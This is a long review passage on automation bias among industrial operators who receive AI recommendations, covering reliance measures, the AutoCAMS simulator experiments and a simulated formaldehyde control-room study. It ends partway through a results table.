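# Automation bias in industrial workers who use AI recommendations, and whether reviewing citations reduces it

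## Automation bias and AI recommendations in industrial work

Automation bias is the tendency to follow an automated recommendation without checking it adequately, or despite available contrary evidence. *Augmentation or erosion*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning, reports that human-factors researchers first described the bias in aviation and medical researchers later documented it in clinical decision support. Automation bias can occur without AI. In *AI Safety and Automation Bias*, Kahn, Probasco and Kinoshita (2024) cite the British Post Office, where users of a faulty accounting system accepted its errors despite substantial contrary evidence. The system led to the wrongful prosecution of 736 sub-postmasters for embezzlement.

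Workers in industrial plants may now receive recommendations from an AI system. A recommendation may include a citation, which is a reference or link to the document (the source) that supposedly supports it. The citation gives workers something to check, but most of the evidence on whether they check it, and whether checking helps them catch wrong advice, comes from people who do not work in plants.

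### An invented case

In a hypothetical case, the outlet valve on a chemical plant's separator drum, a vessel that separates liquid from gas, has stuck nearly shut. The drum is filling, and an operator in the control room gets a high-level alarm. An AI assistant wrongly concludes that the level transmitter has drifted and reads too high. It recommends bypassing the alarm, keeping the feed rate unchanged and sending a technician to recalibrate the transmitter, and it cites the maintenance manual's section on transmitter drift. A second, independent gauge on the drum shows the level rising, and the operator's screen shows that the outlet flow has dropped to a third of its usual value. The cited section exists and describes transmitter drift accurately, but it contains no evidence about whether this transmitter has drifted.

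If the operator bypasses the alarm without checking the second gauge or the flow meter, they make a commission error, which means acting on an automated recommendation that is wrong. This is also automation bias, because the operator could have verified the recommendation by comparing it with independent information, such as an instrument reading or a manual, before acting. A commission error alone does not prove automation bias, because a careful operator could have made the same error if the second gauge and the flow meter had also failed.

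An omission error is missing a problem because the automated system did not flag it. For example, if the assistant also monitors the plant's pumps and shows no warning when one overheats, an operator might overlook the rising temperature because no warning appeared. *Michael is better than Mehmet*, a paper on automated advice in hiring, quotes an older definition of automation bias by Mosier and colleagues that covers both errors. They define it as the use of automated cues as "a heuristic replacement for vigilant information seeking and processing".

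Complacency is the habit of checking an automated system less than its error rate warrants, whether or not an accident follows. An operator who checks a second gauge once a month, when one diagnosis in twenty is wrong, is complacent even in a month when every diagnosis is right. Researchers disagree on how separate complacency and automation bias are. *Complacency and bias in human use of automation* (2010) offers a single model of both, based on how operators divide their attention, and Romeo and Conti (2025), in *Exploring automation bias in human–AI collaboration*, use the terms interchangeably. The distinction is useful here because a citation might change how often workers check without changing what they do after a check.

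Overreliance is accepting wrong advice, measured as the share of wrong recommendations that workers accept. Underreliance is rejecting correct advice, as the operator might do for weeks after the drum overflows, measured as the share of correct recommendations that workers reject. In older writing on automation, Parasuraman and Riley called overreliance "misuse" and used "disuse" to mean neglecting a system out of distrust.

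### AI aids in industrial work

Several kinds of software now advise industrial workers. A fault-diagnosis aid compares sensor readings with the patterns of known faults and displays a probable cause. A recommender proposes a control action, such as a lower feed rate or a new temperature setting. On production lines, visual-inspection aids mark suspected defects in camera images, and a worker then scraps, repairs or passes the part. Assistants that run on language models, the software behind chatbots, answer questions using manuals, procedures and logs.

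Different aids tend to lead to different errors. An inspector who stops looking at unmarked parts risks omission errors, while an operator who takes a valve position straight from a recommender risks commission errors. Much also depends on the degree of automation, which is how much of a task the system performs, from only showing information to diagnosing, recommending and finally acting.

Vendors describe current deployments at both ends of that range, though these accounts are only claims about their own products. Ford (2026), writing for the control-system maker Honeywell in *Industrial AI Is Ready for More Authority*, reports that the company's Experion Operations Assistant predicted potential alarm incidents up to 10 minutes in advance at TotalEnergies' Port Arthur refinery. He also reports that an AI agent in a pilot at Borouge's Ruwais facility identified and corrected abnormal situations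 with minimal operator oversight. Ford gives no rate of false or missed predictions for either site, so his account does not show how much operators need to check the systems.

Emerson's *Industrial AI Is Improving Operator Decision‑Making Without Taking Control* (2026) describes a product closer to the invented case. The Ovation Virtual Advisor answers operators' plain-language questions from control-system documentation, system history and a knowledge base. Emerson states that users can see the supporting evidence to make sure the answer is correct. This leaves the checking to operators, and Emerson gives no figures on how often they do it.

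Emerson does not name the method behind its product, but retrieval-augmented generation is commonly used for this job. Software first searches a document collection, such as a plant's manuals, for passages that seem to match the question, and supplies them to a language model. The model then writes an answer from those passages, often citing them. The search may return a passage about the wrong fault, as in the invented case, or the model's answer may depart from a sound passage.

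### Measures of reliance

Two probabilities describe how a worker responds to advice. Overreliance is P(accept | advice wrong), the probability that the worker accepts a recommendation when it is wrong. Underreliance is 1 − P(accept | advice right), the probability that the worker does not accept a recommendation when it is correct. A worker who could always tell good advice from bad would score 0 on both.

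In a hypothetical example, an operator sees 200 diagnoses, of which 190 are right and 10 are wrong, and accepts 188 of the right ones and 8 of the wrong ones.

- P(accept | advice right) = 188/190, or about 99%
- P(accept | advice wrong) = 8/10, or 80%

Suppose the operator decides correctly in the 2 cases where they reject wrong advice and incorrectly in the 2 cases where they reject right advice. The operator then makes 190 correct decisions out of 200, the same number as the aid alone. The human check has not improved accuracy, which matters wherever the law or a company's rules treat the operator as the safeguard.

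The 80% figure doesn't show whether the operator abandoned a correct view because of the aid or held the same mistaken view all along. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (Raees and Papangelis, 2026), a review of 22 experiments on reliance, describes a method for telling these cases apart, which it credits to Schemmer and colleagues. The experimenter records the worker's own judgement, shows the advice, then records the final decision. The initial judgement, the advice and the final decision can each be right or wrong, which gives eight possible combinations.

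| First judgement | Advice | Final decision | Simple measures | Stricter measures |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong | Wrong | Wrong | Overreliance | Not counted |
| Wrong | Wrong | Right | Appropriate | Not counted |
| Wrong | Right | Wrong | Underreliance | Incorrect self-reliance |
| Wrong | Right | Right | Appropriate | Correct AI reliance |
| Right | Wrong | Wrong | Overreliance | Incorrect AI reliance |
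| Right | Wrong | Right | Appropriate | Correct self-reliance |
| Right | Right | Wrong | Underreliance | Not counted |
| Right | Right | Right | Appropriate | Not counted |

A stricter measure of automation bias considers only cases in which the worker's first judgement was right and the advice was wrong, and gives the share in which the worker gave up the right answer. In the example above, if the operator's first judgement was right in 5 of the 10 cases with wrong advice, and the operator switched to the aid's answer in 3 of those 5, the stricter measure is 60%. The operator also accepted the wrong diagnosis in the other 5 cases, but the measure excludes them because the operator would have been wrong without the aid.

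*A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance* (2024) reaches a similar place from theory. It defines the level of reliance as

γ = Pr[a = y^AI | y^AI ≠ y^H],

where a is the choice that the decision-maker finally makes, y^AI the AI's recommendation and y^H a human's recommendation. Cases in which the two recommendations agree do not count, since they carry no information about which one the decision-maker followed. The framework treats the human recommender and the decision-maker as separate roles. When one worker fills both, y^H is that worker's first judgement, and restricting γ to cases in which y^H was correct gives the stricter measure.

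However, asking for a first judgement may itself reduce overreliance. It is a form of cognitive forcing, an interface step that makes people think before they can accept advice, and Raees and Papangelis list cognitive forcing among the methods that improved reliance. Twenty of their 22 experiments asked participants to decide before seeing the advice, so overreliance in those experiments may be lower than in a control room where the alarm and the diagnosis arrive together. Twenty of the 22 also used lay people or crowd workers, so the methods of measuring reliance are more likely to apply to a plant than the values found.

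Labels vary between papers too. In a scheme by Cabitza and colleagues, which the same review covers, "beneficial over-reliance" means that a worker drops a wrong answer in favour of correct advice. Under the definitions above, that is a success, not overreliance.

### An aid that is right 95% of the time

Following a good aid can be sensible on average and still fail when it matters most. In another example with invented figures, the aid correctly diagnoses 950 of 1,000 alarms, while the operator working alone would correctly diagnose 850. Following the aid therefore produces fewer errors, 50 rather than 150.

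Suppose 10 of the 1,000 alarms are dangerous, like the one for the filling drum, and the aid does badly on them because it learned from few past examples of the fault. It gets 6 of the 10 wrong, while the operator alone would get 2 wrong. The remaining errors fall on the 990 routine alarms. If a routine error causes 1 unit of loss (an hour of off-grade product, say) and a dangerous one causes 1,000, the totals are as follows.

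| Policy | Routine errors | Dangerous errors | All errors | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always follow the aid | 44 | 6 | 50 | 6,044 |
| Never use the aid | 148 | 2 | 150 | 2,148 |
| Follow the aid, but verify advice that would be dangerous if wrong | 44 | 1 | 45 | 1,044, plus time for checks |

The last row assumes that verification catches 5 of the aid's 6 dangerous errors and causes no new ones, and that the operator knows which recommendations to check. An operator cannot know in advance which alarms are dangerous, but can often tell which recommendations would be dangerous if they were wrong, such as advice to bypass a high-level alarm. The result depends heavily on the costs. If a dangerous error cost 10 units instead of 1,000, always following the aid would cost 104 units and never using it would cost 168, which would make the case for always following it much stronger.

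Having workers simply accept fewer recommendations is a poor remedy for overreliance, because they would also reject correct ones. An operator who rejected every recommendation would show no overreliance but would reject 950 correct diagnoses. One who accepted half of them at random would accept 25 wrong diagnoses instead of 50, but would also reject 475 correct ones.

The overall acceptance rate also doesn't distinguish a good checker from a poor one. Given 1,000 recommendations, 50 of them wrong, one operator might accept all 950 correct ones and none of the wrong ones, while another might accept 903 correct ones and 47 wrong ones. Both have an acceptance rate of 95%. If workers accept less advice after an employer adds citations, they may be checking better or may only have become warier. Finding out which requires measuring both how often they accept correct recommendations and how often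 they accept wrong ones.

### State of the evidence

Goddard, Roudsari and Wyatt (2011), in *Automation bias*, reviewed studies from several research fields with a focus on healthcare. They found that most research shows clinical decision support improves overall performance, but that people often fail to recognise the new errors it can introduce. The 95% example shows the same pattern. Romeo and Conti, who summarise the earlier reviews, report that workload, task complexity and time pressure increase automation bias, and that people rely less on the aid when they are confident in their own decision. Experience may help, though experienced users still show the bias.

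Their own review covers 35 studies from 2015 to 2025 with 19,774 participants. They conclude that explaining AI advice often makes a system more acceptable to users without making decisions more accurate, and that putting more effort into verification reduces complacency. The high-stakes fields they name are healthcare, law and public administration, so neither conclusion can be applied directly to control rooms.

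*Augmentation or erosion* describes a medical experiment that suggests how large the effect can be. Dratsch and colleagues showed 27 radiologists mammograms with suggested ratings, supposedly from a new AI product. Very experienced radiologists rated 82.3% of the mammograms correctly when the suggestion was right, but only 45.5% when it was wrong. The product was simulated, and 12 of the last 40 suggestions were wrong, a far higher error rate than the 5% in the example above.

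The second *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare et al., 2026), a synthesis guided by more than 100 experts, states that people show automation bias "in some contexts". It adds that evidence of the bias in tasks with generative AI has accumulated since January 2025, and that the bias's size and persistence appear to vary by task, interface and accountability. The report's examples come from aviation, task monitoring, medical diagnosis and writing with chatbots.

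Bengio and colleagues give most detail on a randomised experiment with 2,784 participants from *Bias in the Loop* (2025). The researchers first surveyed people's attitudes to AI and automation. A week later, they invited them to a seemingly unrelated job, extracting greenhouse-gas figures from tables in company reports. For each of ten tables, participants saw a value "according to the AI" and had to say whether it was correct. Experts had already established the true values, and the researchers had planted four types of error among the suggestions. Bengio and colleagues report that participants were less likely to correct a wrong suggestion when the correction took extra effort, or when they held more favourable attitudes to AI.

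These participants were annotators working through tables, not operators managing a live industrial process. The finding on effort is still the most relevant to citations. In a plant, verification may mean opening a manual, finding the right page and calling a technician in the field while other alarms come in. If extra effort discouraged people in a table-reading task, it could well discourage operators more, though the experiment did not test that.

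## Why trained operators follow wrong advice

Skipped checks explain only some of the cases in which people accept wrong advice. In laboratory experiments on process control, some participants opened every instrument reading that contradicted a diagnosis and then followed the diagnosis anyway. One group at the Berlin Institute of Technology ran the most detailed of these experiments, using a simulator called AutoCAMS. The participants were engineering students who had spent several hours learning to find faults in the simulated system, not experienced plant operators.

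### The AutoCAMS simulator

AutoCAMS is a computer simulation of a spacecraft's life-support system. Its five subsystems control oxygen, nitrogen (which sets the cabin pressure), carbon dioxide, temperature and humidity, and run automatically until a fault occurs. *Human Performance Consequences of Automated Decision Aids* (Manzey, Reichenbach and Onnasch, 2012) used a version with nine possible faults in the oxygen and nitrogen subsystems, including blocked, leaking and stuck-open valves and defective sensors.

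When a fault occurs, a participant who has an automated aid goes through these steps:

1. A master alarm turns red, and a clock starts counting the seconds since the fault began.
2. The aid displays a diagnosis, such as a blocked valve.
3. The participant can check the diagnosis by clicking on a tank, a flow meter or a graph of recent values. Each reading appears for 10 seconds and then disappears.
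4. The participant chooses a repair order from a menu or, with the most automated version of the aid, confirms the aid's plan. The repair takes 60 seconds, and the affected subsystem needs manual control in the meantime unless the aid provides it.
5. If the repair order was right, the alarm turns green. If it was wrong, the alarm stays red, and the participant has to control the subsystem by hand until a correct repair is complete.

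Participants also record the carbon dioxide level every minute and click a "communication link" icon that appears about twice a minute. These two smaller tasks simulate the other work that competes for an operator's attention.

The invented separator drum case has the same structure as the AutoCAMS task. A stuck valve and a faulty sensor are both on the AutoCAMS list of faults, the aid can mistake one fault for another, and operators can catch the mistake by checking independent readings.

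AutoCAMS is the closest laboratory model of checking a recommendation before acting, because it records which readings each participant opens before sending a repair order. Each reading stays hidden until the participant clicks on it. The researchers also worked out which readings a participant needs to confirm or refute each diagnosis, so they can score a check as complete or incomplete without asking participants how careful they were. However, AutoCAMS contains no manuals or other documents, so it can only show how people check advice against instruments.

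### The first wrong diagnosis

Manzey and colleagues recruited 56 engineering students for their first experiment, none of whom had used the simulator before. In a four-and-a-half-hour session, the students learned to identify and manage every fault by hand, and all of them passed a test on the procedures. On the second day, the researchers randomly assigned them to four groups of 14. One group kept working by hand, and the other three received aids with different degrees of automation.

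The aid made no mistakes during practice. The researchers still told participants that it was highly reliable but not perfect, and warned them to check each diagnosis before ordering a repair.

The experiment had five 40-minute blocks. Everyone worked by hand in the first and last blocks, and three of the groups had their aid in the middle three. The aid correctly diagnosed the first 18 faults and misdiagnosed the 19th, at the end of the fourth block, so it was right 95% of the time.

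| Group | What the aid did | Wrong on the critical fault |
|---|---|---|
| Manual | No aid | 1 of 14 (7.1%) |
| Diagnosis only | Named the fault | 6 of 14 (42.9%) |
| Diagnosis and advice | Named the fault and listed the actions to take | 7 of 14 (50%) |
| Diagnosis, advice and action | Also carried out the actions once the participant confirmed | 5 of 14 (35.7%) |

Of the 42 participants with an aid, 18 made a commission error. In the manual group, 13 of the 14 participants identified the fault correctly, so it was not especially hard.

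The manual group's error rate gives a rough estimate of how many people the aid misled. At that rate, about 3 of the 42 participants would have been wrong without any aid, so the wrong diagnosis probably caused about 15 of the errors. That is about 38% of the 39 participants who would have been right alone, which approximates the stricter measure of automation bias. The estimate is imprecise because it depends on a single error in the manual group.

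The aids helped the rest of the time. Participants with an aid diagnosed about 100% of the routine faults correctly, compared with 91% in the manual group. They also worked faster and rated their workload lower. Participants with the most automated aid took 20.9 seconds on average to order the correct repair, compared with about 28 seconds for those with the other two aids.

Manzey and colleagues had expected more commission errors with more highly automated aids, but the differences between the three groups were not statistically significant. With 14 people in each group, the gap between 35.7% and 50% is two participants, so the experiment could easily have been too small to detect a real difference.

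Sarter and Schroeder gave pilots one of two aids for handling ice on an aircraft. One aid identified where the ice was, and the other also recommended what to do. When the aids were accurate, both improved the pilots' decisions. When the aids were inaccurate, pilots did worse than with no aid, even though the feel of the aircraft contradicted the aid. The drop was larger with the aid that recommended an action.

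In an earlier simulator study by Lorenz and colleagues, people with the most automated aid spent more time checking its diagnoses. That aid acted by itself after a fixed interval unless the participant vetoed it, so confirming quickly saved no time. But time pressure differed between the versions of the aid, and Manzey and colleagues consider the result hard to interpret.

### Complete checks that missed the contradiction

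While the aid was right, participants opened 93.5% of the readings they needed to verify its diagnoses, and this figure stayed stable over the three blocks. A general collapse in checking therefore does not explain their poor decisions on the critical fault. They did gradually stop opening readings that were relevant but not strictly necessary, but Manzey and colleagues regard this as efficient rather than complacent, because the remaining readings were enough to catch a mistake.

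Checking fell somewhat as it became more complex:

| What the check required | Share of necessary steps completed |
|---|---|
| Two readings | 97.6% |
| Three or four readings | 93.1% |
| Two readings and two interventions in the system | 91.1% |

In the hardest checks, two faults could produce the same readings, so participants had to intervene to tell them apart. In the drum case, the equivalent might be to move the outlet valve slightly and see whether the flow responds. Participants with the most automated aid completed fewer steps of these checks than the other groups. Most opened the readings but tended to skip the interventions. They were also the only group that never had to carry out control actions after a diagnosis, and Manzey and colleagues suggest that the habit of leaving such actions to the aid carried over to checking.

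However, incomplete checks account for only 7 of the 18 commission errors. The other 11 participants had opened every reading they needed to detect the wrong diagnosis. An employer who looked only at the click logs would have concluded that these 11 had verified the advice, because the logs show which readings participants opened but not whether they compared them with the advice. Logs of opened citations would have the same weakness.

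Participants who caught the wrong diagnosis spent longer on each reading than they had while the aid was right, while those who missed it spent the same time as before. The two groups had not differed in the earlier blocks, so their pace during normal operation did not predict who would miss the error.

Manzey and colleagues infer that many of the participants who erred had looked at the readings without noticing that they contradicted the diagnosis. They compare this to inattentional blindness, in which people fail to notice something in plain view because their attention is elsewhere. They think it unlikely that participants misunderstood the readings, because the contradiction was unequivocal and the participants knew the system well.

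The timing data are inconclusive. A person who notices a contradiction will stop to think about it, so the longer times may be a result of noticing the problem rather than its cause. People who looked only briefly may also have seen the contradiction and quickly dismissed it. Manzey and colleagues acknowledge this uncertainty, and they designed a second experiment to find out what participants had taken in.

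### Three causes of commission errors

The second experiment involved 88 engineering students and only the most automated aid. *Misuse of automation*, an earlier account of the same experiment by Reichenbach, Onnasch and Manzey, describes the preparation in more detail. Students practised finding faults by hand for about four hours on the first day, then took a 45-minute skills test on the second. Only those who passed went on to the experiment. As before, the researchers warned them to cross-check every diagnosis.

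The aid gave a wrong diagnosis at the end of the session. As soon as a participant accepted or rejected it, the simulation stopped and the researchers asked what the aid had diagnosed, which readings the participant had opened, and how the critical readings related to one another. Comparing these answers with the click logs let the researchers separate three causes of error.

| Cause | How the researchers identified it | Participants |
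|---|---|---|
| Incomplete checking | The participant had not opened all the necessary readings | 6 of 11 (55%) |
| Looking without taking in | The participant had opened them all but could not correctly report what they showed | 4 of 11 (36%) |
| Discounting contrary evidence | The participant had opened them all and reported the contradiction, but still followed the aid | 1 of 11 (9%) |

Three of the four people who looked at the readings without taking them in said that the nitrogen flow had been at its standard level, when it had been much lower. They reported what they would have seen if the aid's diagnosis had been correct. The fourth could not recall how two readings compared, although the log recorded that he had opened both. The one participant who knew about the contradiction could give no clear reason for following the aid.

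Of the 77 people who rejected the wrong diagnosis, only 4 could not recall all the readings they had checked, compared with 4 of the 5 who had checked everything and still accepted it. This is better evidence of inattention than the timing in the first experiment. However, participants answered the questions after making their decision, so some may have seen the low flow, accepted the diagnosis for another reason, and then remembered the flow as normal because that fitted their choice.

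Experiments have repeatedly found that people accept wrong advice after a complete check, but the share of errors made this way varies. It was 61% of commission errors in the first experiment and 45% in the second. In an earlier experiment, reported in *Misuse of Diagnostic Aids in Process Control* by Bahner, Elepfandt and Manzey, it was about 20%, and the other 80% followed incomplete checks. Researchers questioned participants immediately after the error only in the second experiment, so the split between inattention and discounting is based on five people.

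The causes probably call for different remedies. Requiring operators to open the flow reading before they accept a diagnosis could prevent errors from incomplete checking, but it wouldn't help those who already open the reading and fail to take it in. Asking them to enter the value, or to state whether it fits the diagnosis, might help them more, though none of these AutoCAMS experiments tested this.

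### Experience of the aid's failures

In these experiments, the researchers told every participant with an aid that it could fail. Seeing it fail had a clearer effect than knowing that it could, but the effect depended on the kind of failure.

Bahner and colleagues studied missed alarms, cases in which a fault occurs and the aid shows nothing. They trained 24 engineering students and later excluded one for not following instructions. For half the students, the aid missed 2 of the 10 faults in training, and the researchers gave feedback after each training unit so that these students would realise it had missed them. The other half trained with an aid that detected every fault, and received only the general warning.

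All of them then worked for 100 minutes and met 14 faults. The aid missed the 10th and 13th faults and gave a wrong diagnosis for the 14th. When it missed the 10th, 80% of the students who had only received the warning made an omission error, compared with 18.2% of those who had seen missed alarms in training. The advantage had almost disappeared by the 13th fault, when the figures were 22.2% and 18.2%. By then both groups had experienced a missed alarm, which suggests that people can learn much the same lesson from a single failure during work as from failures in training.

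The students who had seen missed alarms also checked the system more often while the aid was silent. They opened about 19 readings a minute in the two minutes before a fault, compared with about 14 for the others. However, they did not check the aid's diagnoses any more thoroughly. On the 14th fault, just after the aid had missed two faults, 74% of all the students made a commission error by accepting its wrong diagnosis. The proportion was almost the same in both groups.

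Bahner and colleagues contrast this with an earlier experiment from their laboratory in which the failures in training were wrong diagnoses. Students who had seen wrong diagnoses checked later diagnoses more thoroughly than students who had only been warned. They did not check more while the aid was silent, although this result came from an exploratory analysis.

| Failure shown in training | Checking while the aid is silent | Checking a displayed diagnosis |
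|---|---|---|
| Missed alarms | Increased | No change |
| Wrong diagnoses | No change | Increased |

The students seem to have learned to distrust the unreliable part of the aid rather than all of it. This is sensible when one part is worse than another, but it limits what training can do. Bahner and colleagues conclude that training should include failures of each function that operators rely on. In the drum case, practice with the assistant's missed alarms would probably not prepare an operator for a confident but wrong diagnosis.

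Manzey and colleagues report a commission error rate of 21% in the experiment that used wrong diagnoses in training and 75% in the one that used missed alarms (the 74% above, rounded slightly differently). The gap between 21% and 75% should not be treated as the effect of the training, because each figure covers a whole experiment, including students who saw no failures in training, and each experiment had about two dozen participants.

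The second experiment by Manzey and colleagues gives a cleaner comparison because it varied experience within a single design. Half of the 88 students received a wrong diagnosis at the start of the session. The researchers also varied how many correct diagnoses came before the critical one.

| Wrong diagnosis at the start | Errors after 5 correct diagnoses | Errors after 20 correct diagnoses | All |
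|---|---|---|---|
| No | 6 of 22 (27.3%) | 3 of 22 (13.6%) | 9 of 44 (20.5%) |
| Yes | 0 of 22 (0%) | 2 of 22 (9.1%) | 2 of 44 (4.5%) |

One earlier failure was associated with a drop in commission errors from about 20% to under 5%. The difference was statistically significant but is based on 11 errors in total.

The researchers tracked trust and checking in the two groups that worked through 20 correct diagnoses. Trust in the aid dropped sharply after an early failure and took about 20 correct diagnoses to recover. Checking did not decline as trust returned. Students who had seen the early failure opened 97.4% of the necessary readings over the session, compared with 92.0% for those who had not. A survey of operators' trust in an aid could therefore miss a lasting difference in how they use it.

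### The attention account

*Complacency and bias in human use of automation*, which Manzey wrote with Raja Parasuraman, traces both complacency and automation bias to attention. Operators usually have several tasks at once, and the manual tasks compete with the automated one for attention. An operator with a good aid can give less attention to the task it handles and more to the others, which does no harm while the aid is right. When the aid fails, the operator may not look at the reading that would expose the failure, or may look at it without thinking about what it shows.

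Manzey and colleagues add two feedback loops to explain how this changes over time. Each correct diagnosis by the system raises the operator's trust and makes checking seem less necessary. If checking less has no bad result, the operator checks even less. Each failure has the opposite effect, and they expected a failure to have a much larger effect than a success.

Another explanation is that automation bias is an error of judgement, in which operators see the evidence on both sides but give the aid's advice too much weight. If so, most operators who follow wrong advice should be able to describe the contrary evidence and explain why they rejected it, whereas most should be unable to describe it if the problem is attention.

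The second experiment supports the attention account on this point. Of the 11 people who erred, 10 either had not opened the contrary readings or could not report them correctly. Other results fit this account less well.

Competition between tasks is central to the account, but none of the experiments described here varied the number of tasks. Participants with the most automated aid became better at recording carbon dioxide levels on time as soon as they received it, which suggests that aids free attention for other work. If participants were simply trading attention between tasks, this group should have made more commission errors than the other two groups with aids, but it did not.

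There is little evidence that people become more careless over a session as the system keeps giving correct advice. Students who had seen 20 correct diagnoses made slightly fewer commission errors than those who had seen 5, but not significantly. There is much stronger evidence, from both trust ratings and actual checking, that people become more careful after the system fails.

The same laboratory found that tired operators followed wrong advice less often, which suggests that a lack of attention alone does not explain commission errors. It ran AutoCAMS with 32 engineering students, who each worked one session during the day and another in the early morning, after more than 20 hours awake. Of the 16 who met the aid's first wrong diagnosis during the day, seven followed it, compared with one of the 16 who met it at night.

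The tired students spent longer checking the aid's correct diagnoses, 22.7 seconds on average instead of 19.6, and opened 97% of the necessary readings instead of 92%. They seem to have known they might make mistakes and took more care to compensate, but they also reacted more slowly to the communication icon and reported a higher workload. The result is compatible with the attention account if what matters is where people direct their attention rather than how much they have. It doesn't justify relying on tired operators, because those with the more automated aid had greater difficulty at night when they had to return to manual control.

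*Complacency and bias* states in its abstract that automation bias "cannot be prevented by training or instructions". Consistent with the claim about instructions, participants in the experiments made many errors despite explicit warnings. However, none of the experiments described here included a group that received no warning, so they do not show whether warnings had any effect. Exposure to failures clearly changed how people checked, and participants who saw an early wrong diagnosis made far fewer commission errors, although 2 of 44 students still followed the second wrong diagnosis. The claim holds if "prevented" means stopped altogether, but it does not follow that training is useless.

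Manzey helped develop both the account and most of the experiments described here that test it, so confirmation from other laboratories would be especially valuable. His papers cite some, including a flight-simulator study by Sarter, Mumaw and Wickens in which pilots looked at the indicator showing their flight-management system's mode and still made errors about the mode.

### From the simulator to a plant

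Manzey and colleagues consider engineering students reasonably similar to the people who operate such systems. The students understood the simulated process, which sets them apart from the crowd workers in many studies of AI advice. But they had only hours of practice, while an operator may have years, and no real plant depended on their decisions. Experience alone is unlikely to remove automation bias, because *Complacency and bias* reports it in experts as well as beginners. The student experiments cannot show whether it is as common among experienced operators.

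The error rates are also uncertain because each participant received very few wrong diagnoses. In the first experiment, each person with an aid received only one, which produced a single yes-or-no result. A different fault might have been easier or harder to notice. Across the experiments, the rate of commission errors ranged from about 12% to about 75%, so no single figure can serve as an estimate for a control room.

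An operator may also use the same aid for months or years, while these students used theirs for a few hours. Manzey and colleagues say they cannot tell how this difference affected the size of the effects. The benefit of seeing a failure lasted through a two-hour session, but there is no evidence here that it would last through six months of correct advice. A plant that relied on such training would have to find out how often to repeat it.

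The contrary evidence in AutoCAMS was also unusually clear and easy to reach, because participants could open the decisive reading with one click and it always contradicted the wrong diagnosis. In a plant, the second gauge may be suspect too, or the only way to check may be to send someone outside. Operators there have more reason to doubt the evidence, so deliberately discounting it may cause a larger share of errors than the 1 in 11 that Manzey and colleagues observed. In the drum case, the cited section on transmitter drift could add to this by giving the operator a plausible reason to distrust the accurate gauge.

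## Evidence from control rooms, factories and warehouses

People who work with industrial aids reject good advice as well as accept bad advice. In an experiment at a Siemens factory, workers made far more mistakes by rejecting correct predictions than by accepting wrong ones, and participants in a simulated chemical control room often didn't use good advice. The control-room participants, like those who used AutoCAMS, were mostly students, but the factory workers were doing the kind of work they do in their jobs. None of these studies tested a language-model assistant or an aid that gives citations.

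### A simulated formaldehyde plant

Researchers in Ireland, Italy, Austria and Denmark built a control-room simulator and gave some of its users an AI aid. *Enhancing Control Room Operator Decision Making* (Mietkiewicz, Abbas and colleagues, 2024) describes the simulated plant, which makes 10,000 kg of formaldehyde solution an hour by reacting methanol with air. The plant has six sections and 80 alarms of differing priority, as well as nuisance alarms irrelevant to the operator's task.

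Each participant dealt with three faults of increasing difficulty:

1. The pressure controller on the methanol tank fails, and too little nitrogen flows in to keep up the pressure. The operator has to set the nitrogen flow by hand.
2. The main nitrogen supply fails. The operator has to switch to a backup that takes two minutes to start, and meanwhile slow a pump so that the tank loses pressure less quickly.
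3. A temperature controller fails in the section that recovers heat. Adjusting the cooling water by hand doesn't help, so the operator has to call a supervisor, who sends someone into the plant. Until the repair is done, the operator has to keep the reactor from overheating while many other alarms come in.

The full study had 92 participants, mostly master's students in chemical engineering, with a few university staff (Amazu, Mietkiewicz and colleagues, 2024, *Lessons Learnt From Human-In-Loop Experimental Scenarios For Advanced Automation In Process Safety*). They had an hour of training and then an hour for the three scenarios. Two groups used paper procedures, one with alarms ranked by priority and one with unranked alarms. A third group had ranked alarms and on-screen procedures, and a fourth had these plus the AI aid.

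The effect of the aid is the difference between the last two groups. In the study by Mietkiewicz and colleagues, 23 people had only on-screen procedures and 25 had both the procedures and the aid. The second group could check the aid's advice against the procedures, much as workers could check it against a cited manual.

### How the aid reached its advice

The aid used an influence diagram, a network of probabilities linking the plant's readings, possible faults, the operator's options and the cost of outcomes such as a tank explosion. It produced a recommendation in four steps.

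First, it looked for readings that did not fit together, using the measure

conf(ε) = log [ P(ε₁) × … × P(εₙ) / P(ε) ],

where ε₁ to εₙ are the separate observations and P(ε) is the probability of seeing all of them at once. A value above 0 means that the observations are less likely to occur together than they would be if they were unrelated, which suggests a fault.

Second, it searched for a fault that would explain the conflict. A fault explains the conflict if adding it to the observations brings the measure below 0.

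As an example with invented probabilities, suppose the nitrogen controller is in automatic mode 90% of the time and the nitrogen flow is low 10% of the time, but the two occur together only 1% of the time. The measure is log(0.9 × 0.1 / 0.01), or about 2.2, so the aid registers a conflict. Now suppose the controller is faulty 2% of the time, and all three conditions occur together 0.8% of the time. With the fault included, the measure is log(0.9 × 0.1 × 0.02 / 0.008), or about −1.5, so a faulty controller explains the readings.

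Third, the aid chose the action with the highest expected utility,

EU(a) = Σ U(a, h) × P(h | ε),

where U(a, h) is the value of taking action a if h is the true state of the plant, and P(h | ε) is the probability of that state given the readings. It forecast the plant's condition in one-minute steps over the next ten minutes, so that it could recommend an action before the pressure became dangerous.

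Fourth, if the recommendation was a range of values, a separate program proposed an exact number. Engineers had trained this program by reinforcement learning, in which software learns from the results of its own actions. The operator saw the number only if it lay within the range. In the first scenario, the influence diagram recommended a nitrogen flow between 4 and 7 cubic metres an hour, and the program proposed 5.6.

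The advice appeared in a box on a support screen, next to the alarm list, the procedures and a graph of production. It named the suspected fault and, unlike the full procedure, listed only the steps that the situation required. Participants clicked a button to acknowledge a suggestion, and the button blinked whenever the suggestion changed.

### No wrong advice to catch

The experiment cannot measure overreliance because the researchers did not give participants any wrong recommendations. *Analyzing Operator States and the Impact of AI-Enhanced Decision Support* (Abbas, Amazu and colleagues, 2024), a second analysis of the experiment, treats the aid's suggested settings as "ideally optimal" and scores participants by how far their own settings departed from them. This method counts a different value as an error even if the participant chose it by thinking independently.

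The aid sometimes changed its diagnosis. In the second scenario, it initially diagnosed a fault in the automatic controller, and it identified the failed nitrogen supply only when the flow remained low under manual control. In the third, its first suggestion, adjusting the cooling water by hand, could not solve the problem. But these were ordinary troubleshooting steps, and when they failed, the aid revised its advice without the participant having to notice anything.

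In the drum case, the assistant does not revise its diagnosis, and the operator has to catch the mistake. A high rate of agreement with the formaldehyde aid would therefore not show how the same people would respond to a wrong diagnosis that an assistant stated confidently and never changed.

### Speed, workload and awareness

Mietkiewicz and colleagues analysed the times of 21 people in each group and found that participants with the aid acted sooner. In the table, "first action" is the time until the participant took manual control or made an equivalent first move, and "correct setting" is the time until they completed the required adjustment.

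| Scenario | Measure | Without the aid | With the aid | Statistically significant |
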